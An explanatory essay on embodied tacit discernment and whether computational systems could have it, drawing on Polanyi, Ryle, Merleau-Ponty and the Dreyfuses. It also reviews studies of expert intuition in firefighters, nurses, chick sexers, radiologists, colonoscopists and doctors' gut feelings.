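# Embodied tacit discernment and whether computers can have it

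## What is embodied tacit discernment, and what is claimed for it?

Embodied tacit discernment is the ability to recognize what matters in a particular situation and how to respond, through a living body and without being able to explain fully how. For example, a man comes home and knows that something is wrong before his wife speaks. If someone asks how he knows, he may mention her shoulders or the way she put down a cup, but a stranger who saw the same things would have noticed nothing. He also knows whether to ask her about it right away or make tea first.

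*Tacit* knowledge shows in what a person does or judges, but the person cannot fully put it into words. *Embodied* means dependent on having and using a body, with its senses, movements, internal states and needs. *Discernment* is the act of picking something out, which usually comes before any reasoning. Some philosophers, scientists and religious thinkers hold that these three belong together and that no computational system, meaning a program on a digital computer, can have the combination. Others think that the husband recognises a pattern he has met many times before, and that machines can learn patterns. Much of the dispute's vocabulary dates from between 1945 and 1966, when nearly every computer program consisted of rules that somebody had written.

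### Attending from clues to what they mean

Many later writers start from Michael Polanyi's account in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which begins with the remark that there are things we know but cannot tell. For example, a swimmer may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he keeps afloat and still be able to swim.

In Polanyi's explanation, every act of knowing joins two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is of the thing a person attends to, such as a face. Subsidiary awareness is of the clues the person relies on to attend to it, such as the set of the eyes and mouth. People attend *from* the clues *to* the thing the clues jointly mean, without looking at the clues for their own sake.

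His best-known illustration is a blind person's stick. Someone who gropes along with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against the palm. With practice, the user comes to feel the tip touching the pavement. The hand still receives only jerks, but the user now relies on them as clues for attending to the kerb or the lamppost. This stops working if attention returns to the clues. If someone says the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of the lips, the word loses its meaning. Similarly, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt.

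The same is true of faces. Polanyi noted that the British police used a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

Tacit discernment need not be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his whole body but cannot state the principle by which he balances. Some clues, though, are pre-conscious, meaning they work before or without awareness. Polanyi drew on laboratory evidence for these in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one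 of those syllables appeared, but could not identify which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. In an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

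So people can learn to respond to differences they cannot report. Polanyi claimed a good deal more, extending the idea to the hunches by which scientists make discoveries. He acknowledged in 1962 that such experiments had covered only a narrow part of the subject.

For Polanyi, the body is the only assembly of things that we know almost entirely by relying on it to attend to something else. For example, a hand moving toward the face seems to stay the same size, and the eye muscles and the balance organ of the inner ear help keep it steady without our feeling them do so. Once we have mastered a stick, we rely on it in the same way, and he added that this is also true of tools of every kind and of words. Including words weakens the thesis more than he acknowledged. If a reader's use of print counts as dwelling in an extended body, then all understanding is bodily almost by definition, and it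 no longer follows that understanding needs muscles or a heartbeat.

### The cyclist's rule

A bicycle that leans to the left will fall to the left unless the rider steers left. Gravity pulls the rider further over, while the turn tends to throw the rider back up, as it throws passengers outward in a car. For a lean of angle θ, a speed v and a turn of radius r, the two effects cancel when g sin θ = (v²/r) cos θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Rearranged, that is

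r = v²/(g tan θ)

At a lean of 5 degrees and a speed of 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, because the radius varies with the square of the speed, so a slow rider has to turn the handlebars much further than a fast one. A turn tighter than the formula gives brings the bicycle upright, and a wider one lets it fall. The formula treats bicycle and rider as one mass in a steady turn and ignores the spin of the wheels and the geometry of the fork, so it only approximates a real ride.

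Polanyi gave the rule in a looser form, with the radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Hardly any cyclist has heard of it, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. He concluded that such knowledge is useless to a rider unless the rider has it tacitly. From cases like this he argued much more broadly that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in the tacit, since a person must always understand and apply an explicit statement before it is of any use. For example, a learner driver who has memorised the manual still has to find out by driving what its sentences mean in practice.

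The example also shows the difference between keeping to a rule and consulting it, a distinction the rest of the argument needs. Riders keep to the rule, near enough, at every bend, but none of them consults it. So the fact that people don't consult a rule while they act doesn't settle whether their behaviour follows one, or whether a machine could follow it too.

### Knowing how, skilled bodies and practical wisdom

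In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the idea that acting intelligently consists of looking up a truth and then carrying it out. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle argued that no amount of knowing *that* certain things are so is enough for knowing *how* to play.

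This rests on a regress argument. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers the right principle. People can also consider principles well or badly, so considering one intelligently would require first considering another, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world in which no one can get a loan because no one has any money.

Later philosophers challenged the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Ginet's 1975 reply that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, and so uses the knowledge that this opens the door, without considering any proposition. If people can use a fact without contemplating it, the regress does not start. Defenders of the regress answer that applying the right fact at the right moment is also something people do well or badly, so the regress can start there. Julia Tanney,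 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), thinks that much of this debate misreads Ryle, who used both phrases in a technical sense, using "knowing that" for considering recipes and instructions in order to act and "knowing how" for acting intelligently without doing so.

On any of these readings, a person must at some point simply act, without looking up how. The same is true of computers, since a processor carries out its basic operations without reading further instructions. Pavese even models practical knowledge on programs, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, break a task into steps that the system can already perform. Tanney would resist the comparison, arguing that thinking is something we do carefully or carelessly, whereas digestion merely happens in us. But that is an objection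 to calling a mechanism thoughtful. The regress by itself rules out a mind that works only by consulting a rulebook, and does not show a limit on what machines can do.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1945) approached skill through lived experience in *The Spatiality of One's Own Body and Motility*, a chapter of *Phenomenology of Perception*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* describes him as seeking a path between intellectualism and empiricism. He therefore rejected explanations of skill based on either ideas in the mind or chains of reflexes. A typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard, yet her fingers find them. Merleau-Ponty called this "knowledge in the hands" and held that it is available only when the hands are at work. He cited patients with apraxia, a disorder of purposeful movement. When a doctor asked them to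 touch the nose with the left hand and the right ear with the other, they could describe and picture the action but then put both hands to one ear.

Merleau-Ponty's most interesting case is an organist. An experienced player can sit down at an unfamiliar organ, with more or fewer keyboards and the stops in other places, and be ready to perform after an hour. Merleau-Ponty reasoned that an hour is too short to build new reflexes one by one. Nor does he think the player studies a plan of the instrument, who instead works the pedals, pulls the stops and settles in as one settles into a house. This is evidence against a separate reflex for every key, but much weaker evidence against a learned mechanism that generalises. Such a mechanism would fit rather well with Merleau-Ponty's description of habit as a power to respond to situations of a certain general form with a certain type of solution.

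The oldest of these ideas is Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that it deals with particular cases, which people grasp by a kind of perception that does not belong to any single sense, like seeing that a figure in front of us is a triangle. He therefore advises listening to experienced people even when they offer no proof, because experience has taught them to see correctly. General rules are not enough, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, the learner must also acquire deliberative, emotional and social skills through practice. Practical wisdom requires more than cycling does, because a cyclist's aim of staying up settles what counts as success, while a person of practical wisdom must also judge what is worth doing.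 It is also less purely tacit, because it involves deliberation and reasons.

### Three senses of "computational"

Whether a computer could have any of this depends on what the word "computational" means, and writers slide between three meanings.

In the narrowest sense, a computational system is one that follows written rules. For example, a programmer may instruct a machine to sound an alarm when temperature and pulse both exceed set limits. Polanyi had this sense in mind in 1966. He thought cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, assumed that mental processes consist of performances that people can explicitly identify and that a computer can therefore reproduce. He rejected this assumption because we recognise minds largely by clues we cannot list. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus similarly argued that no set of explicit instructions captures a skill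 such as driving.

A neural network is computational in another sense. Its behaviour depends on a great many numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down a rule for recognising a face. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Charles Lowney (2026), a philosopher in Polanyi's tradition, finds a striking likeness to tacit knowing in the way many inputs that mean little alone combine into an output that means something, through hidden layers whose workings the programmers cannot directly read. In *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) still draws a line between such networks and living creatures, but in a different place, arguing that the networks do not dwell in a body or experience what they process.

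In the broadest sense, a task is computable if some step-by-step procedure, however long, would accomplish it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some exactly stated problems have no such procedure. For instance, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Everything a neural network does on a digital computer is computable, because each step is arithmetic. A network might therefore learn a judgment even if every programmer who tried to write its rules had failed. Showing that a judgment is not computable would take something like Turing's proof, and a nurse's or cyclist's inability to explain what she does falls far short of that.

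### Tacit, bodily, not computable

The argument that computers can't have embodied tacit discernment usually combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that a judgment is tacit, that it is bodily, and that no computer could arrive at it.

Knowledge of grammar is tacit, but it is hardly a bodily skill. A native speaker of English hears that "a red big bus" is wrong and "a big red bus" is right, though few speakers can state the rule about the order of adjectives. Ryle used grammar as an example of something we follow without thinking about it. Speakers can catch the mistake by ear or on the page, without any relevant movement, and signed languages, which use the hands instead of the voice, have grammars too. Children may be able to learn to speak only by living in a body among other people, but that is a separate claim about learning, and it does not follow from the fact that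 speakers cannot state their rules.

Cycling plainly depends on a body, with its weight, its inner ear and its hands on the bars. Yet the physics can be written in one line and worked out on a pocket calculator, and engineers simulate bicycle and rider on a computer to compare ways of steering. This doesn't mean a calculator can ride a bicycle, but it does mean that a skill's needing a body is not enough to show that no computation could do it. Conversely, Turing's problem is perfectly explicit and involves no body, but it is not computable.

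Polanyi also held a separate view that is easily confused with these. He wrote that people are right not to credit a machine with thoughts or feelings, even if it shows every outward sign of having them, because we know a mind only as something that works and dwells in a body. He considered this argument decisive but acknowledged that others contested it. The argument is about what should be called a mind. A machine's success or failure at judging could not be evidence for or against it, so it cannot support a prediction that machines will judge badly.

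### What a body might add

Unlike a computer, the man in the kitchen has a body. His body might give him at least four things that a computer lacks, and these would call for different remedies.

The simplest is access to information. He was in the room and heard the sound the cup made on the table. A nurse at a bedside may likewise smell something or feel clammy skin, while the chart contains only numbers. Private information is what a person on the scene can perceive but the machine's data do not contain. If it accounts for all of a human advantage, better sensors or fuller records should remove that advantage.

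A body might also provide a special way of processing information. The man's stomach may have tightened before he had any thought about his wife, and this may have helped him judge. Sensing the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger or tension, is called interoception. If interoception improves judgment, a machine with exactly the same facts about the cup and the shoulders should still judge less well, unless something in the machine serves the same function.

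Another part of discernment is having something at stake. The wife's trouble is also the husband's, and a cyclist who misjudges a bend gets hurt. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so some facts matter to it and most do not. On one view, discernment comes from having such stakes, and adding sensors to a system that needs nothing and can lose nothing would not give it a basis of its own for telling the important from the trivial.

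Last, a body gives a person a place in a community. The couple have years of shared habits and have corrected each other's readings many times. Polanyi's medical students learn to recognise a disease at the bedside under a teacher, and could not have learned it from the textbook alone. Here the body might matter only as a way into a shared life. This is close to the position of the sociologist Harry Collins. On Lowney's account, Collins thinks that science could in principle make bodily skill fully explicit, and that only the knowledge belonging to a society has not yet been made explicit despite attempts to do so.

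## How do experts judge well without being able to say how?

Psychologists have learned a good deal about how people make judgments like the husband's by studying workers who have little time to deliberate. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience. Each commander recounted a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over each account, looking for every point at which the commander could have acted differently, and found 156 in all.

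Commanders usually thought of only one option. The psychologist Gary Klein had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare them, as he recalled in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), an article he wrote with Daniel Kahneman. In 127 of the 156 cases, or 81%, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do. Commanders had to invent a response in 11 cases and compared options in 18, eight of which came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was beyond the local crews' experience. Most of the officers did not feel that they were making decisions, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

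### One option at a time

Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, and recognises a type of situation known from experience. This recognition brings an idea of what is causing what, an expectation of what should happen next and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response. If it works in imagination, the crew carries it out. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the response or consider the next most typical one, without comparing options side by side.

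In one case, a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. The officer first thought of a standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew, then imagined fastening the harness from behind and saw that it would strain her back. He rejected a standard strap for similar reasons, and then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But the belt is meant to fit over a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Only later did the officer realise that a plain rope would have been better. He had not thought of one because ropes had gone out of use as rescue equipment. Someone who takes the first workable idea depends heavily on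 which ideas come to mind.

The expectations matter as much as the responses. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

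All of this evidence comes from memory, often of dramatic incidents, so it shows how experienced commanders believe they decide. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, the interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons, and turned to other descriptions only when the officers could not give any. They did not set out to score the decisions as right or wrong, so the interviews cannot show how often commanders decide well.

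### What the nurses knew

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses in the same way. According to Kahneman and Klein, these nurses could detect babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. When the researchers questioned them closely about particular babies, the nurses described many warning signs, including several that had not yet appeared in nursing or medical publications. Some of these signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training programme.

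Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system, and nearly every one has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone. The textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late. The nurses looked for combinations. One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watchful. If there were also signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, they would usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling a doctor immediately.

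That is very nearly a set of written rules, but one item on Militello's list of infection signs is the "look of the baby", and a beginner who reads those words still doesn't know what to look for. Applying the rule requires recognizing something it doesn't describe. The fire commanders' rules were incomplete in the same way. Everyone knows to leave when the roof is about to collapse, and the skill is knowing when that is.

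Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with one to three years in intensive care. She suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn the strategies, although five nurses are too few to settle the question. Interviews about remembered cases also cannot show how often hunches are right, because that requires counting the wrong ones too, as researchers have done for doctors' gut feelings.

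### Recognition, or leaving the rules behind?

Herbert Simon, who studied both economics and psychology, wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon's model was chess, where he and William Chase had estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight. This is why masters think of good moves that weaker players never consider. On this view, a nurse recognises that a baby is gravely ill in the same way that a small child recognises that an animal is a dog.

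The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research, gave a different account in a 1980 report for the US Air Force, which described five stages of skill. A novice driver follows rules about things anyone can notice, such as the reading on the speedometer. An advanced beginner also responds to features that take some experience to recognise, such as the smell of burning oil in a kitchen. A competent performer chooses a goal and a plan, and begins to care whether it succeeds. A proficient driver senses that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to work out whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to think about it. The brothers thought that people who cling to rules get stuck at competence, because going further means taking risks and becoming emotionally involved in the result.

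The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that nobody has shown that these stages exist, and that experts often reason slowly, as chess players do when working out a line of moves. Defenders answer that the model allows for experts who reflect on what they are doing. Stuart Dreyfus added that chess is unusual, because a player can picture a future position as fully as the present one. But the officer on the overpass imagined using two pieces of equipment and rejected both, which suggests that experts in other fields look ahead too.

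Simon and the Dreyfuses agree that experts don't consult rules, but disagree about what experts rely on instead. Simon thinks they rely on cues that somebody could list, at least in principle, even if the expert can't. The Dreyfuses think the expert responds directly to the whole situation and no longer needs a list of cues, which is a tool for beginners. This difference can be tested, because if Simon is right, a researcher who finds the cues should be able to teach a good part of the skill quickly.

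### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, but the visible differences, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day of life. A chick sexer opens the bird's vent with gentle pressure and looks at a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Philosophers like the example because many sexers report that they do not know how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

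Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, began with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part that mattered in 18 pictures of male and female chicks. In the circled areas, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this contrast, he agreed that it was the key difference.

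They then gave the 18 pictures, half of them male, to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. About half, at one university, received a sheet of instructions between their first and second attempts. The sheet showed where to find the bead and described it as round like a ball or a watermelon in males, and flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree in females. It included a drawing of each and took about a minute to read. The others, at a second university, made both attempts without instructions.

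| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices given instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices given none | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

The pattern of mistakes is even more revealing than the scores. A minute of reading led the novices to make mistakes on largely the same pictures as professionals with 24 years' experience. Before instruction, the correlation between how well novices and professionals did on each picture was 0.21, so the novices' results accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the professionals' results. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which accounted for 67%.

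The instructed novices would not necessarily have been able to do the professionals' jobs. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. A sexer with a live chick can also press on the bead and watch it change shape, and getting a clear view of it takes skilled hands. The professionals said they had needed, on average, 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types, whereas the novices' instructions covered only the common contrast.

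Even so, the result suggests that experts who can't say how they judge may still rely on cues that can be described. A large part of the visual skill fit on one sheet of paper, though it took outsiders to write it. Some sexers had already come close, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing simple diagrams of the bead in training. Polanyi could reply that the novices still had to see for themselves which beads were round. They did, but they already had that ability, since nearly everyone can tell a curve from a point.

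Horsey adds that feeling as if we take in a whole at a glance is poor evidence of what the mind is doing. Skilled readers feel that they recognise whole words. Yet when Van Orden asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes, which suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them identify a bird too far away to show any detail. One group didn't recognise the jizz of a very common wader because the bird had lost its tail, which they discovered only when it came close.

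### Half a second with a mammogram

Findings from radiology are harder to reconcile with the idea that experts rely on a few nameable features. In 2016 Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal images with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. For a reader who favours neither answer, that means being right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But they did no better than chance when asked to locate the abnormality. They could also tell cancer cases from normal ones at above-chance rates when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one.

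So the radiologists seem to have picked up some quality spread through the tissue, and were not just spotting a lump very quickly. They had learned to detect this quality over thousands of images, and nobody has reduced it to a one-minute lesson. This is closer to the Dreyfuses' picture of a response to the whole than the chick sexers' bead is. But everything the radiologists responded to was in a still image on a screen. A judgment can depend on the whole of something and be very hard to put into words, yet use only information that a camera or scanner has recorded.

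### When to trust an intuition

Experts also have strong intuitions that are wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well that person would do. Reports from the training school showed that the predictions were nearly worthless, but he felt just as strongly as before that he understood each new candidate. He later spent much of his career studying such errors, while Klein studied experts who got things right. They expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 article together, but mostly agreed.

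Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment and a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An environment is regular if cues have stable relationships to later events or to the results of possible actions. It can be regular and still uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off over time. The prices of individual shares lack this regularity, because any public information that could predict a price would already have changed it.

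Chick sexing meets both conditions unusually well. Experts check a trainee's birds, and sexers can settle a disagreement by cutting the chick open. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 35 times out of 36 (97.2%) would have earned nothing. But feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. They kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease.

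Kahneman and Klein argued that people can't tell from how an intuition feels, including how confident they are in it, whether it comes from skill. To decide whether to trust it, they have to look at the environment and at the person's history of learning. A professional may meet these conditions in one task but not in another. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Neither condition includes having a body, and both could apply to any learner, human or machine, that gets corrected often enough in a regular enough world.

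### How skill fades

People can lose a skill if they stop practising it, and researchers have looked for this in doctors who perform colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, the doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer programs can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors who had begun using such a program performed without it.

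*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the program arrived and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain some of the drop.

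A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors' results over 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the last rate was no better or worse than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates stayed almost level, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

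One reason for the difference may be that the experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the program, and so may never have come to rely on it. Timing may also matter, since the Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had given the program up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They point to an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less over the screen when the program is on, which would mean that doctors lose the habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise a polyp.

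Doctors who learn with the program from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six Polish doctors and reported that those who trained with the program did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. Six doctors is a very small sample, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since a program that marks a polyp the trainee has missed also gives quick feedback.

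## How accurate are experts' hunches compared with formulas?

To measure how often hunches are right, researchers ask doctors to record their hunches before anyone knows the outcome. They then follow up all the patients, including those the doctors did not worry about. Interviews with nurses and fire commanders could not show how accurate hunches are.

### Two infections and 44 false alarms

In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders assessed 3,890 children with acute illnesses. At the end of each consultation, the doctor noted whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) compared these notes with later hospital admissions for serious infections,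 most of them pneumonia.

The doctors judged on clinical grounds that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, and only six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. But the doctors had a bad feeling about 46 of the 3,369.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Acting on every bad feeling could therefore have caught two of the six missed infections, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the doctor does next. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and careful instructions to the parents. These are small burdens compared with missing a serious infection, but sending every such child to hospital would be a considerably larger one.

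The feeling was present in 33% of the children with a missed infection and 1.3% of the others, so it was about 25 times as common in the first group (the likelihood ratio). A bad feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23. But the likelihood ratio is based on two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

The strongest common trigger for a gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. Parents know how their child usually behaves, and a doctor may have no other way to find out. Drowsiness, odd breathing and a child who would not laugh also made a gut feeling more likely. Together, the features on the researchers' list explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest may have come from unlisted cues, differences between doctors or chance.

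More experienced doctors reported fewer gut feelings that went beyond their clinical assessment, and their gut feelings were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to notice what triggers the feeling and then treat that trigger as an ordinary clinical sign. If so, some of their tacit knowledge becomes explicit with experience.

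An earlier analysis of the same Belgian project shows why even a very good hunch produces many false alarms. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* (Harley, Latour and Schlapbach, 2019) reports that doctors felt something was wrong in eight of the nine children who had sepsis or meningitis, and in only about 3% of the others. There were nearly 4,000 others, so that 3% amounted to more than 100 false alarms.

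### When researchers count the other signs

Gut feelings did less well in a larger English study. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children who had seen a doctor or nurse about a cough and a respiratory infection. The clinicians felt that something was wrong with 1,706 of them. Of these, 30 (1.8%) went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 48 (0.7%) of the 6,671 children who prompted no such feeling.

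Researchers usually report a difference like this as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it does not happen to. Here, the odds of going into hospital were 30 to 1,676 for children who prompted a gut feeling and 48 to 6,623 for those who did not. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.47. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to go into hospital.

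After Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other predictors of admission, such as the child's age, vomiting and temperature, the odds ratio fell to 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). Two signs of laboured breathing accounted for much of the fall, wheezing and recession (the skin around the ribs sinking with each breath). The clinicians' feelings were related to how sick the children were, but they added nothing measurable to the signs the clinicians had already recorded.

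The clinicians still acted on their feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a bad feeling about and 26% of the others. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, some correct hunches would look like false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues accept that this is possible, but point to two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

The English and Belgian studies also measured different things. The Belgian result concerns the rare cases in which a clinician had a bad feeling despite a reassuring examination. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling for one child in five, most often when they heard crackles in the child's chest, so many of them were probably just reporting that the child was ill. When Turnbull and colleagues tested something closer to the Belgian definition, they found no clear link with admission. However, only 242 children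 met that definition, and the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 4.13, so the hunch could still be either useful or worthless.

Doctors' gut feelings were only modestly predictive in a hospital, where patients are sicker. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with about half of those 46 and about 16% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues call this not significantly predictive, but the confidence interval (1.9 to 5.1) excludes 1, so "weakly predictive" would be more accurate. The ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for doctors still in training, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure the specialists were better. In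 21 of the 23 correct alarms, the child also had a textbook warning sign, such as a rash that does not fade under pressure.

The Riga doctors were more accurate when they felt reassured. They had a sense that 46 of the children would recover without trouble, and were wrong about two.

### Cancer

With cancer, the outcome may take months to appear. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies of family doctors. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). Results varied a good deal between the studies, mainly because of a Danish one whose patients had all already been referred for tests. The other three had very similar results, with a combined odds ratio of 5.43.

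In those three studies combined, about 4.5% of the patients who prompted a gut feeling turned out to have cancer, compared with 0.8% of those who did not. Roughly 19 in 20 gut feelings were therefore false alarms. Nearly half of the cancers occurred in patients who had not prompted one.

Some of the association may arise because doctors look harder for a disease they suspect. In a Norwegian study, doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients about whom they had a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others. A cancer that nobody looks for may not be recorded until after the study has ended.

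Doctors interviewed for the studies in the review said it helped to know the patient. One said that when someone she knew well came through the door, she would notice a change in their colour, to "a magnolia colour" distinct from the pallor of anaemia. Others felt their stomach lurch or the hairs rise on the back of their neck. Records rarely include such cues, so researchers who work from records usually cannot study them.

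Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish family doctors about 1,487 patients with a new problem. The doctors felt alarm in 22% of consultations. They had felt it about 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months. Of all the patients who alarmed them, 12% received such a diagnosis. Unlike in the English study, alarm still predicted serious disease after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 5.3. But Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted for much less, mainly age, sex, details of the visit and whether the patient had any symptom associated with cancer, and not for the findings of a physical examination.

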